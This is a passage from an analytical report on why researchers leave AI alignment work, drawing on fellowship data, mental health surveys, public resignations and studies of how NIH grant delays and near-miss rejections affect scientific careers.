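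The shortage seems to come mainly from a lack of people to supervise newcomers. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many had the money to hire, but each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision fell. They therefore looked for people who could work alone from the start, and judged candidates mostly by having worked with them or by a trusted colleague's recommendation. Several found a three-month fellowship too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

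According to the interviews, AI companies also use their existing engineers to fill many of the jobs that turn safety research into finished products, because external candidates don't know the company's systems. Teams at some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more staff.

Alumni willing to stop doing research have more options. Research managers are especially hard to find, according to Żurek, and they don't need to be outstanding researchers. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) advertised for someone to help double the organisation's staff by filling more than 40 posts a year. If more alumni took such jobs, fewer would leave the field because they couldn't find a place, although MATS can employ only a small share of the year's finishers.

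Pay at AI companies could raise or lower attrition. Good outside options seem to lead people to leave research. According to AlphaGalileo's *Science dropped out*, Polish scientists are less likely to stop publishing than those in the richest countries, and Kwiek and Szymula think one reason may be a shortage of good jobs elsewhere. Most alignment researchers could earn a high salary outside the field. But the companies that pay the most also employ safety researchers, so a large offer may keep someone in alignment work who would otherwise have left a non-profit for a bank. Whether high pay raises measured attrition therefore depends on how many of those who join AI companies do safety work, and on whether the people measuring attrition can identify them.

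Dependence on a few funders affects the average forecast less than the worst case. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for this work. Suppose 30 of the 67 alumni expected to remain after five years depended on one funder, and that funder had a 10% chance of stopping. The average forecast would fall only from 67 to 64, but if the funder stopped, 37 would remain. The reference class is a poor guide to this risk because it covers 38 countries, whose research funders are unlikely to withdraw all at once.

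Todd's estimates exclude such shocks because he assumed that effective altruism would continue in something like its current form. He noted in 2020 that it had not yet been through a major scandal. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the movement lost one of its largest donors. Funding could also grow. Żurek thought that if Anthropic went public, it would probably bring in more money than the field was ready to manage. With so few grantmakers, that money could take a long time to reach people whose fellowships are ending now.

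None of the historical groups had to compete with AI systems for junior work. The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that AI agents now built whole features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and left others to rewrite. The employers still wanted people who could run experiments quickly but expected AI to take over much of that work. Most of the technical organisations thought people who could come up with new research directions would become more valuable within two years.

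Those are employers' predictions, and nobody had formally checked how well the findings from MATS's similar 2024 interviews had held up. When a reader asked, MATS replied that the earlier findings seemed broadly right but that the emphasis was shifting. Żurek also concluded in 2026 that the need for junior researchers would probably keep falling, but that conclusion was based partly on the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. But AI agents have become considerably more capable since late 2025, which makes the early end of the two-to-five-year range more likely.

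Most of these differences suggest higher attrition among new entrants than among earlier ones. A reasonable forecast is that about a third of alumni who finished before 2025 will have left alignment work after five years. For people finishing in 2026, the share seems likely to be closer to half, mainly because so many of them are competing for a small number of beginner jobs. A large expansion in supervised junior jobs would justify lowering the 2026 estimate.

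MATS could check the forecast for its early alumni in spring 2028. By then, all 89 fellows from its first two full cohorts will have been out of the program for at least five years. About 59 would still be in the field if a third had left, 45 if half had, and 80 if only 10% had. Chance would change these numbers by about nine people at most, so the count should tell the forecasts apart if MATS can trace nearly everyone.

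### What the field loses when someone leaves

An exit rate does not show how much harm the exits do. Suppose that someone would have stayed for T more years. Let a be the yearly value of their work, b the yearly value of their replacement's work, and c the one-off cost of recruiting and training that person. The loss to the field is then

L = T(a − b) + c

When someone leaves a junior post for which the employer has several nearly equal candidates, a replacement can do the work about as well, and the employer loses little more than what it takes to replace them. When a senior researcher who supervises five people leaves and nobody suitable applies, nobody does that researcher's work while the post is empty, and the five people lose their supervisor. Two organisations with the same attrition can therefore lose very different amounts.

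Training is also expensive. During its extension, MATS pays each fellow $7,680 a month and provides up to $8,000 a month for computing. If a fellow uses the full computing budget for a year and then leaves, MATS has spent about $188,000 on them, in addition to a mentor's time. Some of their research may still be useful.

The formula also omits what people do after they leave, and leaving may be the right choice for many of them. A fellowship lets people find out whether alignment research suits them, much as first-year courses did for science students at Berea College. One respondent to the MATS survey felt out of place in the AI safety community afterwards, but called this "maybe a realization for the better?" Another was unsure whether moving into technical research because of MATS had been a good thing. If people like these find work they are better at, persuading them to stay would make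 them less useful, even though it would raise the programme's retention figure.

Some people who leave the field continue to help. In a comment on Todd's article, Matt Lerner argued that people who drift out of effective altruism may keep its values, and that spreading those values beyond the movement was part of the aim. Another commenter suggested, as a weak argument, that more people might drift away if the movement's concerns became mainstream, since they could then find colleagues elsewhere. A former fellow who joins a regulator or an ordinary software company's security team might count as lost to alignment while still making AI safer. How often this happens is unknown. Todd estimated how many people dropped out but did not judge whether they had good reasons.

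People in the field often talk about its "talent pipeline", as researchers on science careers have done for decades. The metaphor implies that people pass through fixed stages in order and that anyone who leaves is a leak. In *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, Acelas (2025) gives an optimistic account in which early theorists made the case for AI safety and their supporters then built up skills and organisations, so the field could quickly bring in more people when AI attracted wide attention from 2022 onwards. This is a plausible explanation of how the field grew, but Acelas gives no figures for how many recruits stayed.

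Kwiek and Szymula summarise the arguments of critics of the pipeline picture, who mainly wanted to explain why women leave science. These critics object that the picture treats people as a passive flow and assumes that conditions along the way are fair. It also leads to two standard remedies, recruiting more people at the start and correcting the supposed shortcomings of those who leave. The critics' alternative, "pathways", focuses on the organisations where people work and allows for late entry, time away and careers that don't follow a standard order.

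The criticism applies well to the shortage of supervision in alignment. If senior researchers have no time to mentor anyone else, another thousand course graduates will mostly increase rejections, and helping them all write better applications will mainly change who gets the same few posts. But the pathways approach doesn't predict how many people will stay. Kwiek and Szymula had no data on working conditions and used survival curves, which treat each exit as final. The forecasts for 100 alumni have the same limitation.

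People who worry about attrition can accept all this and still argue that the field loses people it could have used. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes this case for applicants, noting that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for and probably miss good candidates more or less at random. Żurek suggests several remedies that would take little effort. Programmes could tell rejected applicants if they had met the standard, list similar programmes in the rejection email, let applicants who narrowly missed out go straight to another programme's interviews, or share a database of promising candidates.

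An organisation may not find it worthwhile to hire a fellowship graduate who needs two years of close supervision, because it would pay for the training and a competitor might hire the person once they can work alone. The field as a whole would still gain if someone paid. This would explain how employers can find few applicants who meet their bar while capable people leave for lack of a job. Testing this explanation would require comparing graduates who left with those who stayed, for example by having researchers rate both groups' fellowship projects without knowing who had left. No one has published such a comparison.

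How much these losses matter also depends on how long human researchers will be needed. Todd worked through an example in which 10% of highly engaged people leave in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following twenty. About 70% would stay for their whole careers, the average stay would be roughly 30 years out of 40, and much of the group's impact would come more than 15 years in the future. On that view, when a promising junior leaves, the field also loses the senior researcher they might have become. Someone who expects AI to do most alignment research within five years would put little weight on those later years and care more about how quickly a new fellow becomes useful.

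## Interviews and surveys: the reasons people give for leaving

Exit rates show how many people leave and when, but researchers mostly have to ask people why. They have done this most thoroughly with science undergraduates. In two large interview studies, students who left and students who stayed had many of the same complaints, so a list of reasons collected only from people who left is hard to interpret.

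### What science students complained about

For *Talking about Leaving* (1997), Elaine Seymour and Nancy Hewitt interviewed 335 students at seven American universities and colleges, then another 125 at six more to check their tentative conclusions. About 55% had switched out of science, mathematics or engineering, and the rest were about to graduate in one of those subjects. Seymour and Hewitt chose only students who had entered college with high mathematics scores, so a simple lack of ability could not explain why some had left.

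Bad teaching was the most common complaint among switchers, raised by 90% of them and by 74% of the students who stayed. Students described lectures in no clear order and instructors who wrote on the board with their backs to the class. Switchers raised 8.6 problems on average, and stayers raised 5.4. Seymour and Hewitt concluded that switchers had mostly run into more of the difficulties that troubled both groups, and were no less able or determined.

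Their method may have exaggerated the gap between the groups, because they interviewed switchers individually but met many of the graduating students in focus groups, where each person has less time to talk. According to a review in American Scientist, switchers and stayers hardly differed in academic preparation or performance, but the researchers had left out students with weak mathematics scores, which limits this finding. In Chen's national data, low performers were about twice as likely as high performers to leave STEM.

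For *Talking about Leaving Revisited* (2019), Thiry, Weston and colleagues went back to six of the seven original institutions and interviewed 96 switchers and 250 stayers. The table shows some of the complaints they recorded.

| Complaint | Switchers who raised it | Switchers who said it contributed to leaving | Stayers who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor teaching | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Overloaded or badly designed courses | 86% | 31% | 56% |
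| Competitive, unsupportive culture | 81% | 52% | 42% |
| Trouble getting help in time | 80% | 13% | 31% |
| Lost confidence after low grades | 79% | 61% | 44% |
| Money problems | 70% | 10% | 48% |
| Lost interest in the subject | 63% | 61% | 12% |
| Found a more appealing career | 54% | 54% | 4% |

Someone who interviewed only the switchers would put poor teaching at the top of the list. The last column suggests looking further down. Let L be the share of a group who leave, a the share of leavers with a given complaint, and b the share of stayers with it. The chance that a person with that complaint leaves is

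P = aL / (aL + b(1 − L))

If 30% of students leave, then 36% of those who complain about teaching would leave, which is only slightly more than the average, compared with 69% of those who have lost interest. Loss of interest was a much weaker sign in the 1997 study, where 60% of switchers and 36% of stayers reported it. By the same calculation, 42% of students who had lost interest would leave.

Teaching may still be important. Only about four of the 96 switchers had no complaint about it, so bad teaching could be close to a precondition for leaving. Thiry and colleagues also argue that dull lectures often make students lose interest. If they are right, some of the people counted under "lost interest" left because of the teaching, though interviews can't settle whether the loss of interest or the dissatisfaction with teaching came first.

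Seventy percent of switchers had money problems, but only 10% said these had contributed to their decision to switch. The 10% figure could be an underestimate, because a student who takes on more paid work, falls behind and gets a C may give the grade as the reason.

Hardly anyone left for one reason. Switchers in the first study gave an average of 4.2 reasons, and the percentages in the second add up to about 7.5 reasons per person. Seymour and Hewitt found that a "last straw" often triggered the decision, and warned that exit interviews tend to record this event and miss the problems behind it. A fellowship that asks former fellows to tick their main reason for leaving would have the same difficulty.

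### Doctoral students who left and those who finished

For *Leaving the Ivory Tower* (2001), Barbara Lovitts surveyed people who had started doctorates at two American universities in the early 1980s. About 800 replied, roughly 300 of whom had left without finishing. The leavers' undergraduate grades were about as good as the finishers'. Lovitts argued that what happened after they arrived mattered more, especially how well their department explained what it expected and how they got on with their adviser. Many leavers nevertheless blamed themselves. People who see only their own case are unlikely to notice that others in the department left for the same reason.

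The Council of Graduate Schools (CGS) surveyed only people who had finished their doctorates. The 1,406 respondents completed their degrees at 18 universities between March 2006 and August 2008, and they most often named financial support, mentoring or advising, and family support as major factors in their success.

Asking only finishers, like asking only leavers, leaves out the comparison group. If most of those who dropped out also had a grant, a helpful adviser and a supportive family, none of these would explain who finished. The answers are a good guide to what finishers valued and give a reason to test the effects of funding and mentoring, but they can't show how many more students would finish if universities provided more of either.

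### What people in AI safety report

No comparable interviews with leavers and stayers exist for alignment. People trying to enter the field mostly describe practical obstacles. In Australia and New Zealand, 20 people who hoped to work in AI safety and 17 who already did rated 15 obstacles to a career in the field from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extreme). They rated the lack of well-paid local jobs (3.11) and the lack of mentoring (3.03) highest. The lack of mentoring ranked first among those interested in technical work, and the lack of jobs ranked first among those interested in governance. The shortage of local jobs is probably less of a problem for people in London or Berkeley.

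The most widely discussed figures on people already doing the work come from a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, which publishes free psychological tools. It invited responses from anyone who worked, or used to work, on problems such as AI safety, climate change, animal welfare or global health. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, presented the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July.

*Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) summarises the results of a survey of about 80 people. Of the respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 60% had imposter syndrome (a fear of not being good enough for one's position), 59% had experienced burnout, 56% guilt and 54% anxiety. Loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%) and fear of death (22%) were less common. The median respondent chose six problems from a list. Few seemed to have a clinical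 anxiety or depressive disorder, but 52% said their difficulties reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

These percentages are rough. Greenberg said that between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people stopped partway. With 80 answers, the margin of error on the 45% would be about 11 percentage points, even if the respondents were a random sample.

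The respondents were not a random sample. The call described a survey about "psychological challenges", which probably attracted people who had some. People also report more problems on a checklist than in answer to an open question, because the list reminds them of things they would not have thought to mention. People who had already left because of burnout would have raised the figures, but they were probably less likely to see the call. The published results do not separate former workers from current ones, or people in AI safety from people in animal welfare.

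*Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports more favourable results from a broader survey, with most respondents to the 2022 EA Survey saying that involvement in effective altruism had a neutral or good effect on their mental health. That survey did not recruit people to talk about strain, but it under-represents those who left after a bad experience. Rethink Wellbeing, a mental health organisation, opened another community survey in 2026 and promised to publish the results.

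### Moral stakes or insecure work

The figures led people to argue about what causes the strain. Some blame the belief that one's work could affect whether humanity survives, while others blame the working conditions, which resemble those of young researchers everywhere.

Therapists who treat people in the field mostly support the first explanation. The therapists Rodriguez interviewed described clients who live in a constant low-level state of emergency, check the news compulsively, and feel unable to slow down. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, written by a psychotherapist, likewise argues that these problems arise because AI safety is an unusual field to work in.

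In most jobs, another hour of work stops being worth it at some point in the evening. People who believe that the hour might slightly reduce the risk of human extinction may never reach that point. One survey respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". This would explain why difficulty switching off was the most common problem and why more than half of respondents felt guilty. *Knowing too much alone* compares AI safety workers with climate scientists, whose distress grew as the evidence accumulated, but acknowledges that this is an analogy, used because no study of AI safety workers had turned up.

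Supporters of this view also point out that alignment work is well funded compared with academic research, and that many fellowships pay far more than a doctoral stipend. If better-paid people are under just as much strain, they argue, something other than pay must be adding to it.

One reason to think working conditions are responsible is that most of the reported problems are also common in other fields. *Burning out for Academia* (Hanitzsch, Markiewitz and Bodker, 2023) found that 44% of media and communication researchers had considered leaving academic work within the next year, and presumably few of them thought human survival depended on their research. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Fear of death, the item on Clearer Thinking's list most specific to existential risk, was also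 among the least common.

In an online discussion of the survey, Kelly Bene disputes the claim that people in AI safety have more security. She says many of them move between temporary posts that last only months, whereas postdoctoral contracts usually last at least a year, and that each post ends with another application, in competition with friends and colleagues. The National Academies' *Impact of Burnout on the STEMM Workforce* (2025) reports that a workshop speaker named contract work and the expectation of complete dedication to the job among the causes of burnout in science and medicine.

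People in the field also have a reason to prefer thinking that they are exhausted by worry about the fate of the world rather than by the job market, because it is more flattering. Relatedly, Greenberg said on the podcast that some people overwork partly to be admired for it.

Two groups can both reach 45% for different reasons, though, and the surveys asked different questions. Clearer Thinking combined leaving with cutting back, and cutting back might only mean giving up weekend work.

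The academic survey suggests that both sides may be partly right. Among researchers on non-permanent contracts, 53% had considered leaving, compared with 44% overall. But Hanitzsch and colleagues found similar levels of burnout whatever people's employment conditions. If the same is true of alignment, longer contracts could improve retention without reducing burnout much.

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by following the same people as they move from temporary to permanent jobs. If job insecurity is the main cause of strain, strain should fall within about a year of the move. If the moral stakes are the main cause, strain should change little after the move, but it should be higher among people who think a catastrophe is likely and should rise when people become more pessimistic. Rodriguez reports that some respondents felt less anxious once they began concrete work on a problem.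 This fits either explanation, because starting work may make people feel less helpless about the risk, but it may also mean they have found a job.

Researchers could also compare people in alignment work with engineers who work on ordinary products at the same AI companies. These engineers have similar pay and deadlines, but most of them presumably don't see their work as a way to prevent a catastrophe. The comparison would require measuring everyone's job security and beliefs about risk, because the most worried people may also be the most willing to accept a three-month grant.

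Clearer Thinking's sample is too small for a reliable comparison between groups. Splitting 80 people into two equal groups gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points on the difference between them. With 400 people in each group, the margin would be about seven points.

### Accounts from inside the field

Accounts from the Generator Residency, a programme Constellation hosted in summer 2026, suggest other causes. One resident arrived with good connections in AI safety and was fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in the field. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the AI safety work they had already been doing.

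Workload seemed to be only part of the explanation. Many people in the field in the Bay Area work, live and spend their weekends together, so the resident could leave the office and still hear about AI at lunch, at home and at parties. Someone who had a secure job or doubted that AI was very dangerous could have the same trouble.

Several residents had problems with management. More senior colleagues did not always make clear what they wanted, and sometimes forgot tasks that were not urgent. A field that rewards people for responding to emergencies may attract managers who neglect routine work. But bad management is common everywhere. As with the complaints about teaching, one would need to know how many of those who stayed had equally bad managers before blaming it for people leaving.

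Organisers also worry about people who come to alignment in mid-career. A lawyer or security engineer with ten years' experience may accept the case for working on AI risk and still find no post that uses that experience. They may also have a partner who can't move and a good job to return to. No one knows how many people this has affected. Such departures could easily be missed, because someone who looks into the field for six months and then goes back to a law firm may never appear in any programme's alumni figures.

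One person, who had given up a career working with children in order to do more good, described years of strain that made them unhappy and unproductive long before they left their new work. They carried on partly because many people they knew were suffering and still working. When they finally tried to return to their old career, they could no longer do it as well.

### Public resignations

Safety staff at AI companies sometimes explain publicly why they are leaving. Their statements are usually about the company rather than exhaustion or pay.

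Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI working on the control of very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the company had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to do similar work. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month earlier, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. He then founded a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such systems, left in October 2024 to do policy research more independently.

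Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. He wrote that he had often seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, and that he hoped to study poetry.

By most definitions, only Sharma was leaving the field. The other three changed employers or moved to related work, so their resignations are better evidence about why people leave particular companies than about why they leave the field. Someone who thinks safety research is worthwhile but distrusts their employer has a good reason to move if another organisation will hire them.

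Four well-known people are also a poor sample of everyone who resigns. People who leave over a principled disagreement have a reason to publish a letter that people who want a higher salary or are tired of Berkeley usually lack.

Some people also had a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. A leaver's silence before that announcement was very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

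### Thinking about leaving and leaving

Clearer Thinking found that 45% of its respondents had considered cutting back or leaving. This figure measures dissatisfaction and is not a forecast that nearly half will leave. In the middle forecast for fellowship alumni, about 8% leave each year. At that rate, fewer than one in five of the respondents who had considered cutting back or leaving would leave in a given year, even if every leaver came from that group. Many people think about quitting after a bad month, then stay because the project improves or they find that the alternatives are worse.

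Intentions could still help predict who leaves if researchers followed the same people over time. If, for example, 20% of those who said they were considering leaving had left a year later, compared with 4% of everyone else, employers could use the question as an early warning. Clearer Thinking promised its respondents full anonymity, which probably made them more honest but makes it very difficult to find out who left.

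Asking people before they decide, as the Stinebrickners did at Berea College, would also reduce the problem of people simplifying their reasons afterwards. Someone interviewed only after switching out of science might mention nothing but discovering a love of economics. An alignment programme could ask its fellows twice a year about their funding, manager, health and plans, and later compare the answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed.

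People close to the respondents could provide a further check on their accounts. A project planned for autumn 2026 was to interview people in AI safety about how the work had affected their relationships and, where possible, to talk to their partners, relatives, friends and former colleagues. An old friend may have noticed someone becoming exhausted or withdrawn months before that person did. But friends have their own biases, especially if they disliked the career change.

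Even good surveys of intentions would miss people who want to stay but can't. A researcher whose grant ends in March may truthfully say in January that they have no plans to leave, and still be looking for software jobs by April.

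## Funding gaps and near-miss grants: what happens when money stops

It is hard to tell how often researchers leave a field because their money ran out, since funders usually stop paying for a reason. A lab that loses a grant may have been doing poor work, and its staff might have left anyway. The best evidence comes from natural experiments in academic science, in which funding arrived late or applicants narrowly missed a grant.

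### When US health grants arrive late

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds biomedical research mainly through the R01, a grant that usually lasts four or five years. The head of the lab can then apply to renew it, but only about 20% of renewal applications succeed. Even successful labs may get their money late, because Congress has not passed a budget or reviewers turned down the first version of the application.

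In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, the economist Wei Yang Tham and three colleagues studied R01 grants that expired between 2005 and 2018 and that the NIH then renewed. Every lab therefore got its money in the end, but about one in five waited more than 30 days for it, and half of those waits lasted 88 days or longer.

Tham and colleagues used payment records from 33 universities to identify who had worked in each lab during the year before its grant expired. They matched these people to tax and unemployment insurance records to find their US employers and earnings. About 4,200 worked in labs with one R01 and 13,500 in labs with several.

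The researchers then compared how much the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If Y is the share of people with no job in the US, the effect of a delay is

effect = (Y late, after − Y late, before) − (Y on time, after − Y on time, before)

Subtracting the change in the on-time labs removes departures that would have happened anyway. In on-time labs with one R01, the share not working in the US rose from 4.2% in the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years afterwards. The rise was about three percentage points larger in late labs.

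| Group | Effect of a delay on the share not working in the US |
|---|---|
| Everyone in labs with one R01 | +3.0 points |
| Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers | +6.1 points |
| Technicians, lab managers and other staff | +2.6 points |
| Faculty | +0.3 points |
| Everyone in labs with several R01s | −0.9 points |

The last two figures are small enough to be due to chance. Faculty usually have long-term contracts with the university, but a postdoctoral researcher's salary often comes from the grant.

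Tham and colleagues describe the three-point effect as an increase of almost 40%, which is easy to misread because it is relative to the 8.1-point rise in the share of people without a US job in on-time labs. Compared with the 12.3% of people in those labs who had no US job at the end of that rise, the increase is about a quarter. In absolute terms, a delay pushed about three in every 100 people out of US employment, and six in every 100 among doctoral students and postdocs.

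The effect on university employment faded. Just after a late renewal, people were five percentage points less likely to work at a US university, but within about two years the staff of on-time labs had left in similar numbers. Many people seem to have left sooner because of the delay but would have left eventually anyway. Counting only the people still at a university five years later would have shown almost no effect, even though the increase in people with no US job lasted all five years.

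Delays also reduced earnings. People from late labs who had some US earnings every year earned about 20% less than those from on-time labs. Staff from late labs were more likely to take another university job but no more likely to take a new job in industry, which might have paid more. This suggests that they had to accept whatever post was available. The earnings estimate is less certain than the employment one because it leaves out everyone who went abroad or stopped working.

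### Labs with a second grant

Late renewals could be a sign of a badly run lab. A disorganised lab head might submit the paperwork late and also be unpleasant to work for, in which case staff would leave labs with late renewals more often even if the delay itself did no harm.

If disorganisation were the cause, people should also leave labs with several R01s when one of the grants is late. Departures from these labs did not rise, and the margin of error makes a true increase of more than about one point unlikely. The obvious difference is that the lab head could pay salaries from another grant. An earlier study by Tham found that spending collapsed during a gap in labs with one R01 but fell only modestly in labs with more.

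Other checks support this interpretation. Employment in late and on-time labs followed similar paths before the grants expired. The late labs with one R01 had published slightly more than the on-time ones, so they do not look weaker. Controlling for how many times a lab resubmitted its application changed the main estimate only from 3.0 to 3.2 points.

The test is imperfect because labs with several R01s had about twice as many people, and a well-known lab head may find it easier to place staff elsewhere, with or without a spare grant. But anyone who blames the departures on bad management rather than the delay has to explain why bad management drives people out only when the lab has no other money.

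Longer delays did not clearly do more harm. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the share without a US job by 4.5 points, and longer gaps raised it by 1.1 points. The difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that short gaps are worse, but the figures do suggest that most of the damage happens early. When a grant expires, neither the lab head nor the staff know whether the money will come in two months or never. One lab head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had already started another job by the time the money came. Another had to warn staff six months ahead if their funding was not secure, under the university's union contract.

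Because of such warnings, the estimates probably understate the effect of insecurity. People in a lab whose renewal came through at the last minute may also have started looking for jobs, but the study counts that lab as on time.

### Leaving US employment and leaving science

Tham and colleagues checked the 2020 US census to separate people who had stopped working from those who had moved abroad. Slightly more than half of the additional people without US jobs were missing from it and had probably emigrated. Among doctoral students and postdocs, the share was about 70%.

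They then searched for these people in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers that covers every country. Of the three-point increase, 2.6 points (87%) came from people who had no US job and published nothing in a given year, and 0.4 points came from people who were still publishing. For doctoral students and postdocs, almost all of the increase came from people who were not publishing.

Tham and colleagues infer from this that most of those pushed out also did less science. That is probably right for the doctoral students and postdocs. It is less clear for technicians and lab managers, because many of them never published much, so a lack of later papers is weak evidence that they did less science. Some of the others may also have joined companies abroad that don't publish. The three-point figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how many people with no US job had left research,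 although some who took US jobs outside research will have left as well.

### Rejected by a narrow margin

A refusal is a bigger shock than a delay. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant between 1990 and 2005 with those who narrowly missed one. All had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The two groups looked alike beforehand on every characteristic measured, but the winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

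One near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. Disappearing means never again applying for or receiving an NIH grant. The figure overstates how many people left science, because it includes anyone who moved to a company lab or got foundation funding instead. The effect is still large for people who had already spent a decade or more in training.

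The scientists who stayed in the system after a near miss published about as many papers as the narrow winners, but more of their papers were highly cited. Over the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The gap was similar over the next five years. The near-miss group had also received about $270,000 less per person from the NIH in the first five years.

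Wang and colleagues suggest that failure can make people stronger. Alternatively, rejection may have driven out the weaker scientists, raising the average ability of those who remained without anyone improving.

Simple arithmetic shows when selection could be the whole explanation. Suppose 80 of 100 narrow winners and 68 of 100 near misses stayed, and each published ten papers. At the reported rates, the winners would have about 106 highly cited papers and the near misses about 109. If rejection had not changed anyone's work, those 68 people would have written the same 109 papers after winning. The 12 extra people who stay after a win would then need to have written a negative number of highly cited papers, which is impossible, so selection alone can't explain the difference in this example.

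It could if retention were lower. If only 50 winners and 38 near misses stayed, they would have about 67 and 61 highly cited papers, respectively. The 12 who left would then have needed about five highly cited papers between them, or 4% of their papers, which is close to the average for all scientists.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on the real data. They removed winners until both groups had the same retention rate, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall. This made the remaining winners look as good as possible, but the near-miss group still did better.

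The check assumes that everyone who stayed after a rejection would also have stayed after winning, which may be false. Scientists count as staying only if they deal with the NIH again. A rejected scientist may reapply only if their recent papers have done well, while an equally successful winner may move to a company or to other funders and drop out of the data. The two groups of stayers would then contain different kinds of people, and removing some of the winners would not make them comparable.

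The estimates are also less precise than you would expect from thousands of papers, because papers by the same person tend to do well or badly together. When Wang and colleagues used a stricter method that accounted for each applicant's score, the advantage in highly cited papers was only just statistically significant.

### Applicants who stop applying

Rejection can affect a career without ending it. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) followed people with recent doctorates who applied for a €250,000 early-career grant in the Netherlands. (The Matthew effect is the tendency for early success to bring more success later.) The funder ranked applicants and funded everyone above a fixed line, so those who narrowly missed the grant could be compared with those who narrowly won it.

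Of the applicants who narrowly won a first grant, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly missed. Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in funding than the narrow losers, excluding the first grant, and 28% of them became full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers. Publications and citations did not jump at the funding cutoff, so the first grant does not seem to have made the winners measurably better scientists.

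Part of the gap arose because the losers stopped competing. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied for a mid-career grant, but only 40% of the narrow losers did. The share who win is the share who apply multiplied by the success rate among applicants:

winners: 0.59 × 0.44 ≈ 0.26

losers: 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15% would have won. Fewer applications would then explain roughly five of the 16 percentage points between the groups, or about eight using the winners' success rate. So roughly a third to a half of the gap came from people not applying, assuming the extra applicants would have been as good as those who did apply.

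Bol and colleagues found that the losers had not left academia or the country more often than the winners. Some of the people who disappeared from the NIH system in the American study may also have kept their jobs and stopped applying to the NIH.

A much larger replication by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), described in *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect'*, covered more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. It found that early success led to later funding, mostly because previous winners applied more often. Rejected applicants who came back also had better-cited papers, but this pattern was not consistent across funders, and the team thought selection was the likelier cause. The evidence that rejection discourages people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves those who remain, so a fellowship should not assume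 that good applicants benefit from being rejected.

### Postdoctoral awards

The NIH also funds individual postdoctoral fellowships. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied everyone who applied between 1980 and 2000, including those turned down. A fellowship led to about one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 20%. This finding is about output rather than retention, and someone can publish one paper fewer and still have a long career.

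Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, used an outcome closer to retention, whether applicants later won NIH research grants. Among people who applied between 1996 and 2008, a fellowship raised the chance of winning such a grant by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points. NIH institutes did not always fund applications in order of score, so the researchers could not simply compare applicants on either side of a funding cutoff. Instead, they matched people who won fellowships with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. This leaves more room for hidden differences, because staff may have had a good reason to skip a high-scoring application.

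At those rates, the NIH would have to award between 12 and 16 fellowships for one more person to win a research grant later. An award cost about $49,000 in 2008, so each additional grant winner cost roughly $600,000 to $780,000. The effect is modest partly because most rejected applicants were not left without funding. Many found a postdoctoral job on somebody else's grant or reapplied. The study therefore compares having one's own project and money with whatever rejected applicants found next. Having no money at all could have a much larger effect.

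More time in temporary posts does not necessarily bring more job security. Heggeness and colleagues cite earlier research by Su, who found that people who spent longer as postdocs did not get better academic jobs afterwards.

### An $85 million attempt to reduce attrition

In 1991 the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation began the largest attempt to test whether better support keeps doctoral students from leaving. Its Graduate Education Initiative ran for ten years at ten leading American universities and cost almost $85 million. It covered the humanities and related social sciences, where attrition was high. Earlier programmes that gave money to individual students had failed, so the foundation paid departments on condition that they changed how they ran their doctorates. Departments set clearer timetables, reviewed progress earlier and kept some money for students close to finishing.

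*Program Design and Student Outcomes in Graduate Education* (Groen, Jakubson and colleagues, 2006) compared students in 51 of these departments with students in similar departments that got nothing, before and after the initiative began, and found modest improvements. *Inside the Black Box of Doctoral Education* (Ehrenberg, Jakubson and colleagues, 2006) estimated that attrition fell by perhaps two to four percentage points and that degrees took about six or seven weeks less.

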